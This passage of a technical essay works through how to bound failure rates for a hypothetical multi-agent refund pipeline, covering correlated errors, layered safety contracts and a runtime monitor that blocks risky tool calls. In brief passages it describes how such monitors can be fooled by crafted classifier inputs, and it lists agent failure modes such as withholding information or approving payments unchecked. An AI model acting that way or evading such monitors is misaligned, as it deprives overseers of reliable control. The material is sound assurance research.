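In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) study practical drift, in which operators deliberately and gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and take the lack of accidents as proof that this is safe. In the refund shop, drift might begin when someone lets the checking agent skip claims under $20 to save time.

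The method starts with a risk model that links initial causes to a hazard and then to an accident, with barriers in between. Each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed. A safety indicator combines a countable quantity with a threshold and a period, for example, at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. The method then uses operational data to update the probabilities in the model.

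The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centre line using a camera and a neural network. If the centre line is hard to see, a barrier should disengage the network. Denney and Pai use invented numbers:

1. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity starts at 0.75.
2. Its indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations in poor visibility.
3. After deployment, operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. It then fails in four of ten operations, and its integrity falls to 30/42, or 0.714.
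4. The estimated probability of an obscured centre line rises from 0.05 to 0.067.
5. With both changes, the model's probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49.

The overall risk category stays at "low", so someone who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If the operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

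The example also shows how easily such updates can mislead. A barrier whose integrity was still 0.75 would fail more than twice in 47% of ten-operation periods, so this indicator would often give false alarms. The new integrity of 0.714 mixes tests of the original barrier with results for the relaxed one, which worked only 60% of the time. The calculation also counts the other six operations as successes for the barrier, even though it assumes that the centre line was visible in them. If the barrier was not needed, those operations provide no evidence about it. Counting only the four failures would reduce the estimated integrity to 24/36, or 0.667, and increase the risk ratio.

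### What to retest after an update

When the shop detects or makes a change, it has to decide which of its evidence still applies. Bensalem and colleagues list the question of how guarantees should degrade under drift among the open problems for agents. For the refund pipeline, a reasonable division would be:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of request | Results for the old kinds | The new kind, and the overall bound with the new mix |
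| Changed tool | Results for runs that don't use it | Runs that use it, and any proof that makes assumptions about it |
| Edited prompt or replaced model | Proofs about the payment code | The failure bound, the attack tests and the runtime monitor's probabilities |
| Replaced judge | Payments that clerks have checked | How many wrong payments the judge misses |

The shop can compare the old and new versions before switching. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes an anytime-valid test that gives each prompt to both models, scores the responses, and raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. No alarm may mean that the difference is small or that the test hasn't run long enough. Establishing a new failure bound of 0.1% still takes about 3,000 runs of the new version without a failure.

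Those runs can be much cheaper than the original ones. The shop already knows the correct payment for each of its 3,000 spring requests, so code can check the new payments against them, which saves clerks 50 hours of checking. At 10 cents a run, the test would cost $300. But if developers edit the prompt until it passes on these requests, the shop will need new ones for the final test. The spring requests also include no furniture, so they can't test how the system handles it.

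Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety checks may no longer apply if a provider replaces the model without notice. The shop would then have to retest while customers wait for their refunds. Until the new version passes, the shop could let the agents propose payments and have clerks approve them.

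## Combining error rates across steps without assuming independence

The failure bounds from test runs apply to the refund pipeline as a whole. If the invented shop could calculate the pipeline's failure rate from the error rates of its steps, it would have less to retest after changing one step. The usual method multiplies probabilities as if the steps failed independently. How much that assumption affects the result depends on how the steps are connected.

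Suppose the agents take five steps to decide on a refund: they identify the order, look up the price, read the tracking record, find the rule that applies and calculate the amount. Each step goes wrong in 1% of runs, and a single error makes the decision wrong, an arrangement engineers call a series. If the errors are independent, the decision is wrong in 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90% of runs. The worst case is 5%, so assuming independence makes little difference.

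Now suppose two checks look at every wrong decision and each misses 5% of them. The checks are redundant, because the shop pays wrongly only if both miss. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of wrong decisions. But if they always miss the same ones, the figure is 5%, 20 times as high.

### The Fréchet bounds

Both worst cases come from the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If failure A has probability a and failure B has probability b, then

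max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

These limits follow from P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B), where the last term is subtracted because a + b counts runs with both failures twice. P(A and B) cannot be negative, so P(A or B) is at most a + b. Runs with both failures are included in both A and B, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. Similarly, P(A or B) is at least the larger of a and b because it includes every run with either failure. Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1.

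With more than two failures, the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of all the rates, and the probability that they all occur is at most the smallest rate. The five steps therefore produce a wrong decision in between 1% and 5% of runs, and the two checks both miss between 0% and 5% of wrong decisions. Narrowing these ranges requires some information about how the failures overlap.

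Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a formula for the cases in between. Written for failures, it is

P(A and B) = ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a)) · √(b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. For two failures with a probability of 5% each, it gives:

| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the lowest possible) | 0% | 10% |
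| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Positive correlation makes it less likely that a series of steps will fail, but more likely that redundant checks will all fail. The relative effect is much larger for the checks. A correlation of 0.2 makes it nearly five times as likely that two checks both fail, but reduces the chance that at least one of two steps fails by only a tenth.

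The range of possible error rates widens as a series gets longer. With 100 steps at 1% each, the chance of at least one error is 63% if the steps are independent, but could be anywhere from 1% to 100% if they are not. The worst case for a series is never more than about 1.6 times the figure under independence. For redundant checks, that ratio has no upper limit. If the shop adds a third check that also misses 5%, the estimate assuming independence falls to 0.0125%, while the worst case stays at 5%.

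One pipeline can contain both structures. If the decision is wrong in at most 5% of runs, and at most 5% of wrong decisions get past both checks, the shop pays wrongly in at most 0.25% of runs. Assuming independence throughout would give 0.012%. The manager's limit of 0.1% lies between the two, and nearly all the difference comes from the checks, so the shop should measure how often both checks miss the same wrong decision. It should use the agents' real mistakes for this, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

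### When independence overstates or understates risk

Published claims about independence seem to contradict each other, mainly because they concern different structures. Lin and colleagues measured steps in series by running an agent 512 times in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying each step's success rate predicts that 49.0% of runs would have no error in the first 20 steps, but 62.2% had none. For 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%. Assuming independence overstated the risk because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

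Some of that clustering came from differences in difficulty between games. The correlation between an error and earlier errors was 0.079 across all runs, but only 0.035 among runs of the same game.

Assuming independence understates the risk when a system fails only if several attempts or checks fail together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes calling a model several times and acting on the consensus, and assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently. Suppose five calls each have a 5% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, and the majority answer is used. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time. If the calls always err together, it is wrong 5% of the time. If errors always occur in exactly three calls at once, it is wrong 8.3% of the time, which is worse than a single call.

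Assuming independence is risky because running a model with a new seed changes its random choices but not its systematic errors. Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed 5.2%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) make a claim that does not fit this division. In *Beyond pass@1*, they expect correlated errors to make long tasks fail faster, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This is impossible if a single error ruins the run and the error rate of each step is fixed. A confused agent then makes its additional errors in runs that have already failed, and the fraction of runs that fail over n steps with error rate p can never exceed np.

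Their expectation could still be right for other reasons. Later steps in a long task may have higher error rates than the same steps done separately, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic. Agents can also repair some mistakes. This is a form of redundancy, because a run then fails only if a step goes wrong and the repair fails too. Lasting confusion makes it more likely that both happen.

The data from Khanal and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 23,392 runs with ten open models, the average score for partly completed software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

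Other evidence suggests that repairs often fail. After a first wrong step in ALFWorld, the agent got back to where it had been about 60% of the time, but completed the task in only 10% of such runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents correct themselves.

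### The chain rule

An exact calculation is possible with conditional rates. Among runs that have no error before step t, let λₜ be the share that go wrong at that step. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(no step fails) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

This formula is correct for any dependence between steps because each rate is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. It has the same form as the formula for independent steps, but the conditional rates can differ a lot from the ordinary ones. Suppose a late step fails in 1% of all runs, and half of the runs already contain an error by then. If the correlation between a failure at this step and an earlier error is just 0.05, the step fails in 1.5% of the runs that already contain an error and in only 0.5% of the others, which is the rate the chain rule uses.

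Measuring a step's conditional failure rate requires knowing which runs reached that step without an error, because only those runs count. If each step has a 1% conditional failure rate, fewer than half of the runs remain after 69 steps, so estimates for later steps are less precise.

An agent's stated confidence in each step may be wrong, so multiplying these confidences can give a wrong estimate for the whole task. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues with chains of four questions, the model's overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as dependence between the questions did.

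### Four bounds for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues use both the Fréchet bounds and the chain rule in their 2026 proposal for agent safety, which has three layers:

- The user layer checks before the agent observes the world whether its plan fits the request, the policy and ethical rules.
- The operational layer checks the observed conditions against the operational design domain and decides how much autonomy the agent may have.
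- The functional layer keeps the agent within physical limits, such as a maximum force, while it acts.

In the paper's example of a care robot, the user layer would reject a plan to go through a bathroom with the cameras on. The functional layer would stop the robot when a resident steps into its path.

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the layer guarantees, and with what probability, if a given assumption holds. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's assumption.

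The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold, so for this calculation the layers are in series. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that they hold, c₁₂ the probability that layers 1 and 2 both fail, and c₁₂₃ the probability that all three fail. The paper illustrates its four formulas with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%:

| Formula for the probability of safety | Data needed | Result |
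|---|---|---|
| B1: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 | Each layer's success rate, which testers can measure separately | At least 77.0% |
| B2: B1 + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃ | Also how often each pair fails in the same run | At least 83.0%, according to the paper |
| B3: B2 − c₁₂₃ | Also how often all three fail in the same run | 82.6% |
| B4: p₁ × P(2 holds, given 1) × P(3 holds, given 1 and 2) | Each later layer's success rate in runs where the earlier guarantees held | 85.7% |

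B1 equals 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, which is the Fréchet bound for a series. Bensalem and colleagues consider it the most practical for now because it needs the least data. They treat B4, the chain rule, as the eventual goal.

B2 is not a valid lower bound as printed. If all three layers fail in a run, B2 subtracts that run three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the run as safe. In the paper's example, B2 gives a minimum of 83.0%, which is higher than the exact value of 82.6%. Adding back only the two largest pairwise failure rates fixes this. With the paper's figure of 2% for each pair, the corrected bound is 81.0%.

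B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree. They differ here because their illustrative inputs are inconsistent. B4's 94% conditional rate for the operational layer implies that the operational and user layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, but B3 uses 2%. The 85.7% is therefore not evidence that the chain rule gives a better result than B3.

Multiplying the three rates gives 78.7%, which is lower than the exact 82.6% because the layers share some failures. Bensalem and colleagues recognise that assuming independence is pessimistic here, but they warn in an appendix that more shared failures make B2 look better while the true risk rises. If each layer's rate stays fixed, the true risk falls, because the same failures affect fewer runs. The warning would be right if the layers were backups for each other, or if whatever causes the shared failures also made each layer fail more often.

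### The argument for separate layers

Why should there be three layers and not one good safety filter? Bensalem and colleagues argue that the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Permission has to come before the agent acts, because many actions are irreversible. Nobody can confirm that the environment is suitable before observing it, or that a movement is safe before it begins. They then consider what happens when a design merges two of the layers:

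- If it merges the user and operational layers, it must either judge the environment before seeing it or risk starting on a plan that nobody has authorised.
- If it merges the operational and functional layers, its verdict on the environment can change at every moment of the movement, so the functional layer has no stable assumption to rely on.
- If it merges the user and functional layers, it still has to do the two checks at different times, so it contains two layers with a hidden boundary.

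This is a good argument for checking at three different times, but a weaker one for using three separate components, because under the paper's definition, any single component that performs all three checks in order counts as a hidden version of the paper's own design. That makes the claim that three layers are necessary almost impossible to refute.

The practical reason to separate the layers is to measure each one. But a team can also bound the failure rate of the whole system from complete runs, without knowing anything about its layers. Separate rates are most useful for finding the weakest layer, or for reusing evidence about the others when one layer changes. They are less useful when the language model behind several layers changes, because according to the paper, all the rates then have to be estimated again.

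Bensalem and colleagues respond to the objection that developers could train safety into the model directly. They see training as complementary, because it helps a system handle perception and language but does not provide a certificate. Because three checks in a row may be too slow, they limit the proposal to agents that have more time to plan than the checks take. They also concede that a layer could achieve perfect safety by blocking everything, and they have no theory of how to balance safety against usefulness.

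### Calculating the worst case for one run

The four formulas assume a fixed series of three layers, but an agent may combine series and redundant steps differently in every run. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating the worst case for the actions an agent has taken. The team, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, uses it in a runtime monitor. Before each tool call, the monitor calculates an upper limit on the probability that the call would break a policy, and blocks the call if the limit is too high.

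A simpler monitor would first turn each uncertain fact into a yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the monitor would treat both as harmless. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to send a document to an outside company. The agent does the following:

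1. It redacts a.txt and saves the result as i1.txt.
2. It combines i1.txt with b.txt and saves the result as i2.txt.
3. It copies i2.txt to res.txt.
4. It tries to send res.txt to the outside company.

The monitor starts with three probabilities: 90% that a.txt is sensitive, 20% that b.txt is, and 10% that the redaction fails. The policy is a set of logical rules written in Datalog. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed, a combined file is sensitive if either part is, and a copy is sensitive if the original is. Applying these rules to the agent's actions produces a derivation graph, which connects each fact to the facts it depends on.

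| File | Probability of being sensitive, under independence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| i1.txt | 90% × 10% = 9% | min(90%, 10%) = 10% |
| i2.txt | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% | 10% + 20% = 30% |
| res.txt | 27.2% | 30.0% |

The worst case is possible if the redaction fails only when a.txt is sensitive and b.txt is not. If the company blocks every transfer with a risk of 30% or more, the monitor stops this one, but a monitor that assumed independence would allow it.

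The gap is small here, but it grows when the agent relies on repeating a step. If the agent redacted a.txt twice with the same tool, assuming independence would lower the estimate to 20.7%, while the worst case would stay at 30%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that a tool that misses a piece of personal data once will miss it again.

### From a linear programme to a faster approximation

In this example, applying the Fréchet bounds at each step gives the worst case. But this method overestimates the probability when the same fact affects the outcome in more than one way. Suppose the agent makes two copies of a file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, then combines them. Adding the copies' probabilities gives 40%, but the correct figure is 20%, because the combined file is sensitive only when the original is.

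The exact method avoids this by considering all the facts together. It assigns an unknown probability to every combination of true and false facts and solves a linear programme, which maximises a sum subject to linear constraints:

- Maximise the total probability of the combinations in which res.txt is sensitive.
- Give probability zero to every combination that breaks a rule, such as one in which a copy is sensitive but its original is not.
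- Match the known probability, or range of probabilities, of each starting fact.
- Make all the probabilities non-negative and their total 1.

The result is distributionally robust, meaning it holds for every pattern of dependence consistent with the known rates. But the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The example has six facts and 64 combinations, while a run with 30 facts would have more than a billion.

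Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. Pairs are enough to express the rules because one can split any rule with more than two inputs into rules with two. For example, the probability that i1.txt is sensitive equals the probability that a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails. With 30 facts, the approximation has 496 entries.

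These entries form a matrix M, which must be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀMw is at least zero for every list of weights w. Entries that come from a probability distribution always satisfy this condition, because wᵀMw is then the average of a squared number. Maximising under such a condition is called semidefinite programming, and the time it takes a computer grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

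The approximation is sound, meaning that its answer is never below the exact worst case. Every joint distribution allowed by the linear programme produces a matrix that satisfies the approximation's constraints. Some matrices that no distribution could produce also satisfy them, but including these can only raise the maximum. The monitor may therefore block a safe action, but it never allows an action whose worst-case risk is above the threshold.

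A sound answer can still be too high to be useful. The printed constraints omit the requirement that the probability of a pair be at least zero and at most the probability of either fact. Adding these limits would lower the approximation's answer for the file example from about 50% to the correct 30%. The good results in the experiments suggest that the software includes them.

### How well the method works

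Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on 197 agent trajectories from Intercode-NL2Bash, a set of shell-command tasks, and 377 from ATBench, a set of tool-using tasks. The Intercode tasks did not involve sending data anywhere, so the team added a final step that shared the output. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%.

At the strictest threshold, the semidefinite method blocked every unsafe action on both Intercode and ATBench, for a recall of 1.000. Sampling that assumed independence had a recall of 0.600 on Intercode and 0.884 on ATBench. The semidefinite method took 221 milliseconds on average on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, while Praline, an earlier method that also allows for dependence, took 1,015 and 7,227. But Praline was faster on a separate set of security problems with known correlations, at 330 milliseconds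 against 1,927.

The recall of 0.600 exaggerates the danger of assuming independence. The starting probabilities were ranges, and the sampling method chose values at random within them, while the exact calculation could use the highest. In a later experiment, the team gave the sampling method the upper end of each range, and its recall on Intercode was much better:

| Threshold | Independence, random values | Independence, upper values | Semidefinite method |
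|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.600 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.702 | 0.830 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.636 | 0.939 | 1.000 |

Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the choice of values. The definition of "unsafe" also favours the semidefinite method, because it uses the worst case. The worst case includes independence as one possibility, so the estimate that assumes independence can never be higher than the worst-case estimate, apart from sampling error. The experiment shows how often the two estimates fall on different sides of a threshold, but not how many real leaks either method would prevent.

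In the same experiment, assuming independence instead overstated the risk of combining sensitive files when the team specified that those files tended to occur together. At the strictest threshold in this case, 39% of the actions the sampling method blocked were safe, compared with 2% for the semidefinite method, which could account for the correlation.

### Limits of the worst-case approach

The classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates in the agent tests were random numbers, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform with real tools. The team also left out tasks with more than 12 starting facts and rules, because their exact answers would have taken too long to calculate. The approximation's accuracy on larger agent tasks is therefore unknown.

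In practice, a team would estimate each rate from labelled tests, with a Clopper–Pearson limit like the one for test runs. With ten such limits, the team would need 99.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence that all ten hold.

The method assumes that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often. This is a strong assumption, since someone who controls a classifier's input may find wording that the classifier misses. The worst case covers every dependence between failures, but not failure rates higher than the stated ones.

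Someone also has to specify what each tool does to sensitive data, which is easy for copying a file but hard for a script the agent has just written. If the specification is wrong, the calculated limit may be too low.

On long runs, the upper limit can approach 100% and become useless. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper limit on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% under independence. Known correlations can lower the limit, but a team has to measure or justify them first. Otherwise, the monitor has to block the action or refer it to a person, who may stop paying attention if this happens too often.

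## What can be assured for a pipeline of several agents

The formulas for combining steps and checks are the same whether one agent does all the work or several share it. But they all need an error rate for each part, and an agent's error rate can change when it works with other agents.

Suppose the shop tests its deciding agent on order records that clerks have prepared, and the agent decides wrongly in 1% of cases. That rate may not hold in the pipeline, where the agent works from the reading agent's summary instead. If the tracking page fails to load and the reading agent reports the parcel as "lost", the deciding agent will probably accept this as fact and correctly apply the refund policy to a parcel that may not be lost. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction was enough to lower many models' accuracy, and in the pipeline the reading agent chooses the wording of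 the summary.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj and colleagues) measured, in its main experiment, how much one agent's failures depend on another's. Two copies of the mid-sized open model mistral-small-24b worked in sequence on 6,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code judged the results. The second agent failed on 37% of all tasks, including 1.4% of those where the first agent had succeeded and 92% of those where it had failed. Hard tasks that both agents fail could explain some of this difference. But when the stronger Grok 4.5 went first, the second agent's failure rate dropped to 5.9%, although its own model was the same. It would therefore be wrong to reuse the 37% figure for a pipeline with a different first agent.

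### Failures between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of such systems into a taxonomy called MAST. They derived 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 traces, and a language model then helped to label a larger set. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks. The modes fall into three categories, and Elina (2026), in *Maat*, quotes their shares from the paper's current revision:

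| Category | Share | Some of its modes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task or role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | The checking agent negotiates with the customer |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | The reading agent leaves out an earlier claim for the same parcel |
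| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all | The checking agent approves a refund without opening the order record |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't give the probability that a run will fail. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the mix of failures may be different for newer models. The list is still useful for deciding what to test.

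MAST describes agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that work for different parties and keep information private. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but an act that is loyal to one party can be a failure for the other. The refund shop would face this problem if the carrier's own agent answered questions about lost parcels.

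Some failures appear only when agents interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. Testing each agent alone could not have revealed either problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes more generally that checking every component cannot replace checking the system.

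The arrangement of the agents affects how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Across 260 configurations, agents that worked separately and merged their outputs amplified errors in the traces 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked outputs before combining them.

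Neither factor is a ratio of final failure rates. If a single agent fails on 6% of tasks, an arrangement that failed 17.2 times as often would fail on more than 100% of them. The effect on final performance ranged from an 80.8% improvement with a coordinator on financial analysis to a 70% decline with separate agents on planning tasks. On planning, where each step constrains the next, all four arrangements did worse than one agent. Extra agents also tended to hurt once a single agent's accuracy exceeded 45%. These are only tendencies, because the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted explains just 37% of the variation in performance. But refund decisions also consist of dependent steps, so the shop should test whether one agent would do better than three.

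### A majority vote of three checkers

Suppose the shop replaces its checking agent with three checkers that vote, and each gives the wrong verdict on 5% of payments. Let q be the probability that any given pair is wrong about the same payment, and t the probability that all three are. Then

P(majority wrong) = 3q − 2t

Adding up the three pairs counts a payment that all three checkers get wrong three times, so the formula subtracts it twice.

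| How the checkers' errors overlap | q | t | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 0.7% |
| Half of each checker's errors common to all three, the rest made alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Always all three together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always exactly two together | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

The last row is the worst case. On 1,000 payments, the three checkers make 150 errors in total. A majority is wrong only when at least two checkers err on the same payment, so the majority can be wrong on at most 75 payments, compared with 50 for a single checker.

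The second and fourth rows have the same pairwise correlation, 0.47, but the vote is three times as likely to be wrong in the fourth. The shop therefore has to measure how often all three checkers fail together, as well as how often each pair does. Instead of using the vote, it could require all three to approve a payment. Together they would then miss no more wrong decisions than the best of them does alone, but they would stop more correct payments, because one mistaken objection would be enough to block a payment.

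### Measured correlation

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that sorts records of network traffic by how dangerous they look. Two of its three agents make predictions, and the third decides what to do with them. On 82,332 records, the two predicting agents were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8% of records. Both were in fact wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many, and the correlation between their errors was 0.61.

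One of the two predicting agents is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compares each record with similar past ones. Neither is a language model. Their methods are very different, but both were trained on the same data and use the same 30 features.

The shop can't apply the factor of 3.53 to its own checkers, because the largest possible factor depends on their error rates. With error rates near 20%, the joint rate can be at most about 5 times the independent prediction, while with rates of 5% it can be 20 times. Applying the correlation instead is more sensible, though still speculative. If each pair of 5% checkers had a correlation of 0.61, both would be wrong on 3.2% of payments, and the majority would be wrong on between 3.2% and 6.8%. That range includes the 5% error rate of a single checker, so even if the shop knew the correlation, it couldn't tell whether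 voting was better than using one checker.

Correlation also weakens a common safeguard, calling a person when agents disagree. In the traffic study, 57.2% of all errors occurred when the two agents agreed, as did 90.6% of the dangerous errors, those that rated a threat too low. The second figure is high partly because the system chose the more severe rating whenever the agents disagreed, which prevented most dangerous errors in those cases. When the team enlarged the random forest, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the agents disagreed less often and the system rated slightly more threats too low.

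Bhardwaj and colleagues provide measurements for language models. They kept the first of the two agents the same and varied the second, with 6,000 tasks for each pair:

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

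When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. This figure reflects both shared weaknesses and errors passed along, because the second agent worked from the first one's output. A secondary experiment separated these causes by using agents that never saw each other's work. Two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. For two different models, the figure was 62 to 64%.

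Using a different model therefore helps, but much of the correlation remains. Some tasks may be harder for every model. The experiment's 160-token limit on each agent's answer may also have contributed, because different models can fail on the same tasks when the answers are too long to fit. Choosing a model from another company brought no consistent further benefit, although these comparisons included only one such model.

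The team calculates that if three copies of an agent each failed on 39% of tasks and their failures were independent, a majority vote would fail on 34%. In one joint distribution that fits the measured correlation, the vote fails on about 37%, so adding two agents would lower the shop's failure rate by about 2 percentage points.

### A contract for each agent

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also proposes a way to certify several agents together. Each agent has a contract with four kinds of terms, here with invented examples for the deciding agent:

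- **Preconditions** must hold before it starts. It has the order record of the right customer.
- **Invariants** must hold while it works. The refund is never more than the customer paid.
- **Governance policies** limit its authority. It may not call the payment tool.
- **Recovery actions** repair minor violations. If its explanation doesn't name the policy rule, it writes a new one.

Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. A single hard violation breaks the contract, while a soft one is acceptable if the agent recovers within a set number of steps.

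An earlier version of the framework multiplied the agents' success rates, and a rate for the handoff between them, to get a lower bound for the whole chain. This assumes that, given a valid handoff, the second agent's success is independent of what happened inside the first. In the main experiment, multiplying the two agents' rates gives 38.1%, but both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks. Assuming independence underestimated reliability here, as it usually does for steps in series. The paper's warning about exaggerated reliability applies instead to redundant agents.

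The new bound does not assume independence. It takes four steps:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and record which ones fulfil their contracts.
2. For each agent and each pair, and for each group of three if possible, count the tasks on which every member succeeded. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of these rates.
3. Make the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% confidence.
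4. Consider every joint distribution of successes and failures that fits the intervals, and use a linear programme to find the lowest probability that all agents succeed. This is the certified bound.

If all the intervals are correct, the true distribution is one of those considered, so its success probability cannot be below the minimum. The programme resembles the one that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for single runs, but adds measured overlaps to narrow the range.

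Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four copies of a model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The last row of this table is not from the paper. It treats the 717 results as an ordinary test of the whole group:

| Evidence | Lower bound on the probability that all four succeed |
|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 24.6% |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 41.2% |
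| Direct count of tasks on which all four succeeded | About 50% |

The Fréchet bound, which uses only the agents' individual success rates, would be zero if the four rates averaged 75% or less. Measuring overlaps gives a much better bound, but the direct count is better still and needs no linear programme. The certificate offers even less with two agents, because the only pair is the whole system and the method amounts to an ordinary end-to-end test with a slightly wider interval.

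When failures are rare, the certificate needs many more runs than direct testing. If the shop's three agents all succeed on every test, bounding the chance of any failure at 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with direct testing. The certificate, which uses only single agents and pairs, would need about 8,200. The linear programme would also be far too large for a pipeline with 50 agents.

Calculating a bound from a standard model of correlated failures can produce a false bound, though it might seem easier. The team simulated three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, with every pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. The usual model implies that all three succeed in 39.2% of cases, but the simulated figure was 33.0%. Both figures are consistent with the same individual and pairwise success rates. A supposed 95% lower bound from the fitted model was correct in 36% of simulations with 250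 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the bound more precise around the wrong number.

### Whether the certified bound holds

The theorem holds if the tasks are independent and come from the same source as future tasks, and if the agents keep working in the arrangement that produced the data. However, the paper offers the certificate specifically for pipelines that nobody has run from end to end, and it can fail for those pipelines.

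Suppose the shop tests its reading and deciding agents on the same 10,000 requests, but gives the deciding agent records prepared by clerks. Both agents succeed every time, so the certified bound is close to 100%. In the pipeline, the reading agent writes 4 March as 04/03, and the deciding agent reads it as 3 April. Parcels that arrived too long ago for a refund then appear to qualify. The pipeline pays refunds it should refuse, even though each agent behaves exactly as it did in the test, and the certificate does not reflect these errors.

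The distributions in the linear programme did not include the pipeline's true distribution of successes, because the test measured a different arrangement. The paper defines a certificate as covering only the tasks, model versions and arrangement from which it came. That conflicts with using it for an untried pipeline, and with the claim that it is a safe default whenever end-to-end results are missing. This matters in practice, since a new first agent changed the second agent's failure rate sixfold in the experiment with Grok 4.5.

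The certificate could be useful in a narrower situation, where the shop runs the complete pipeline but can't afford to have clerks judge every agent's work in every run. The clerks could instead judge the work of a random pair of agents in each run, and the overlaps would then come from the real arrangement.

Even a valid certificate bounds only the chance that some agent breaks its contract. If the contracts don't rule out duplicate payments, all three agents can fulfil them and the shop can still pay twice.

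### Failure ranges and a vote that can fail

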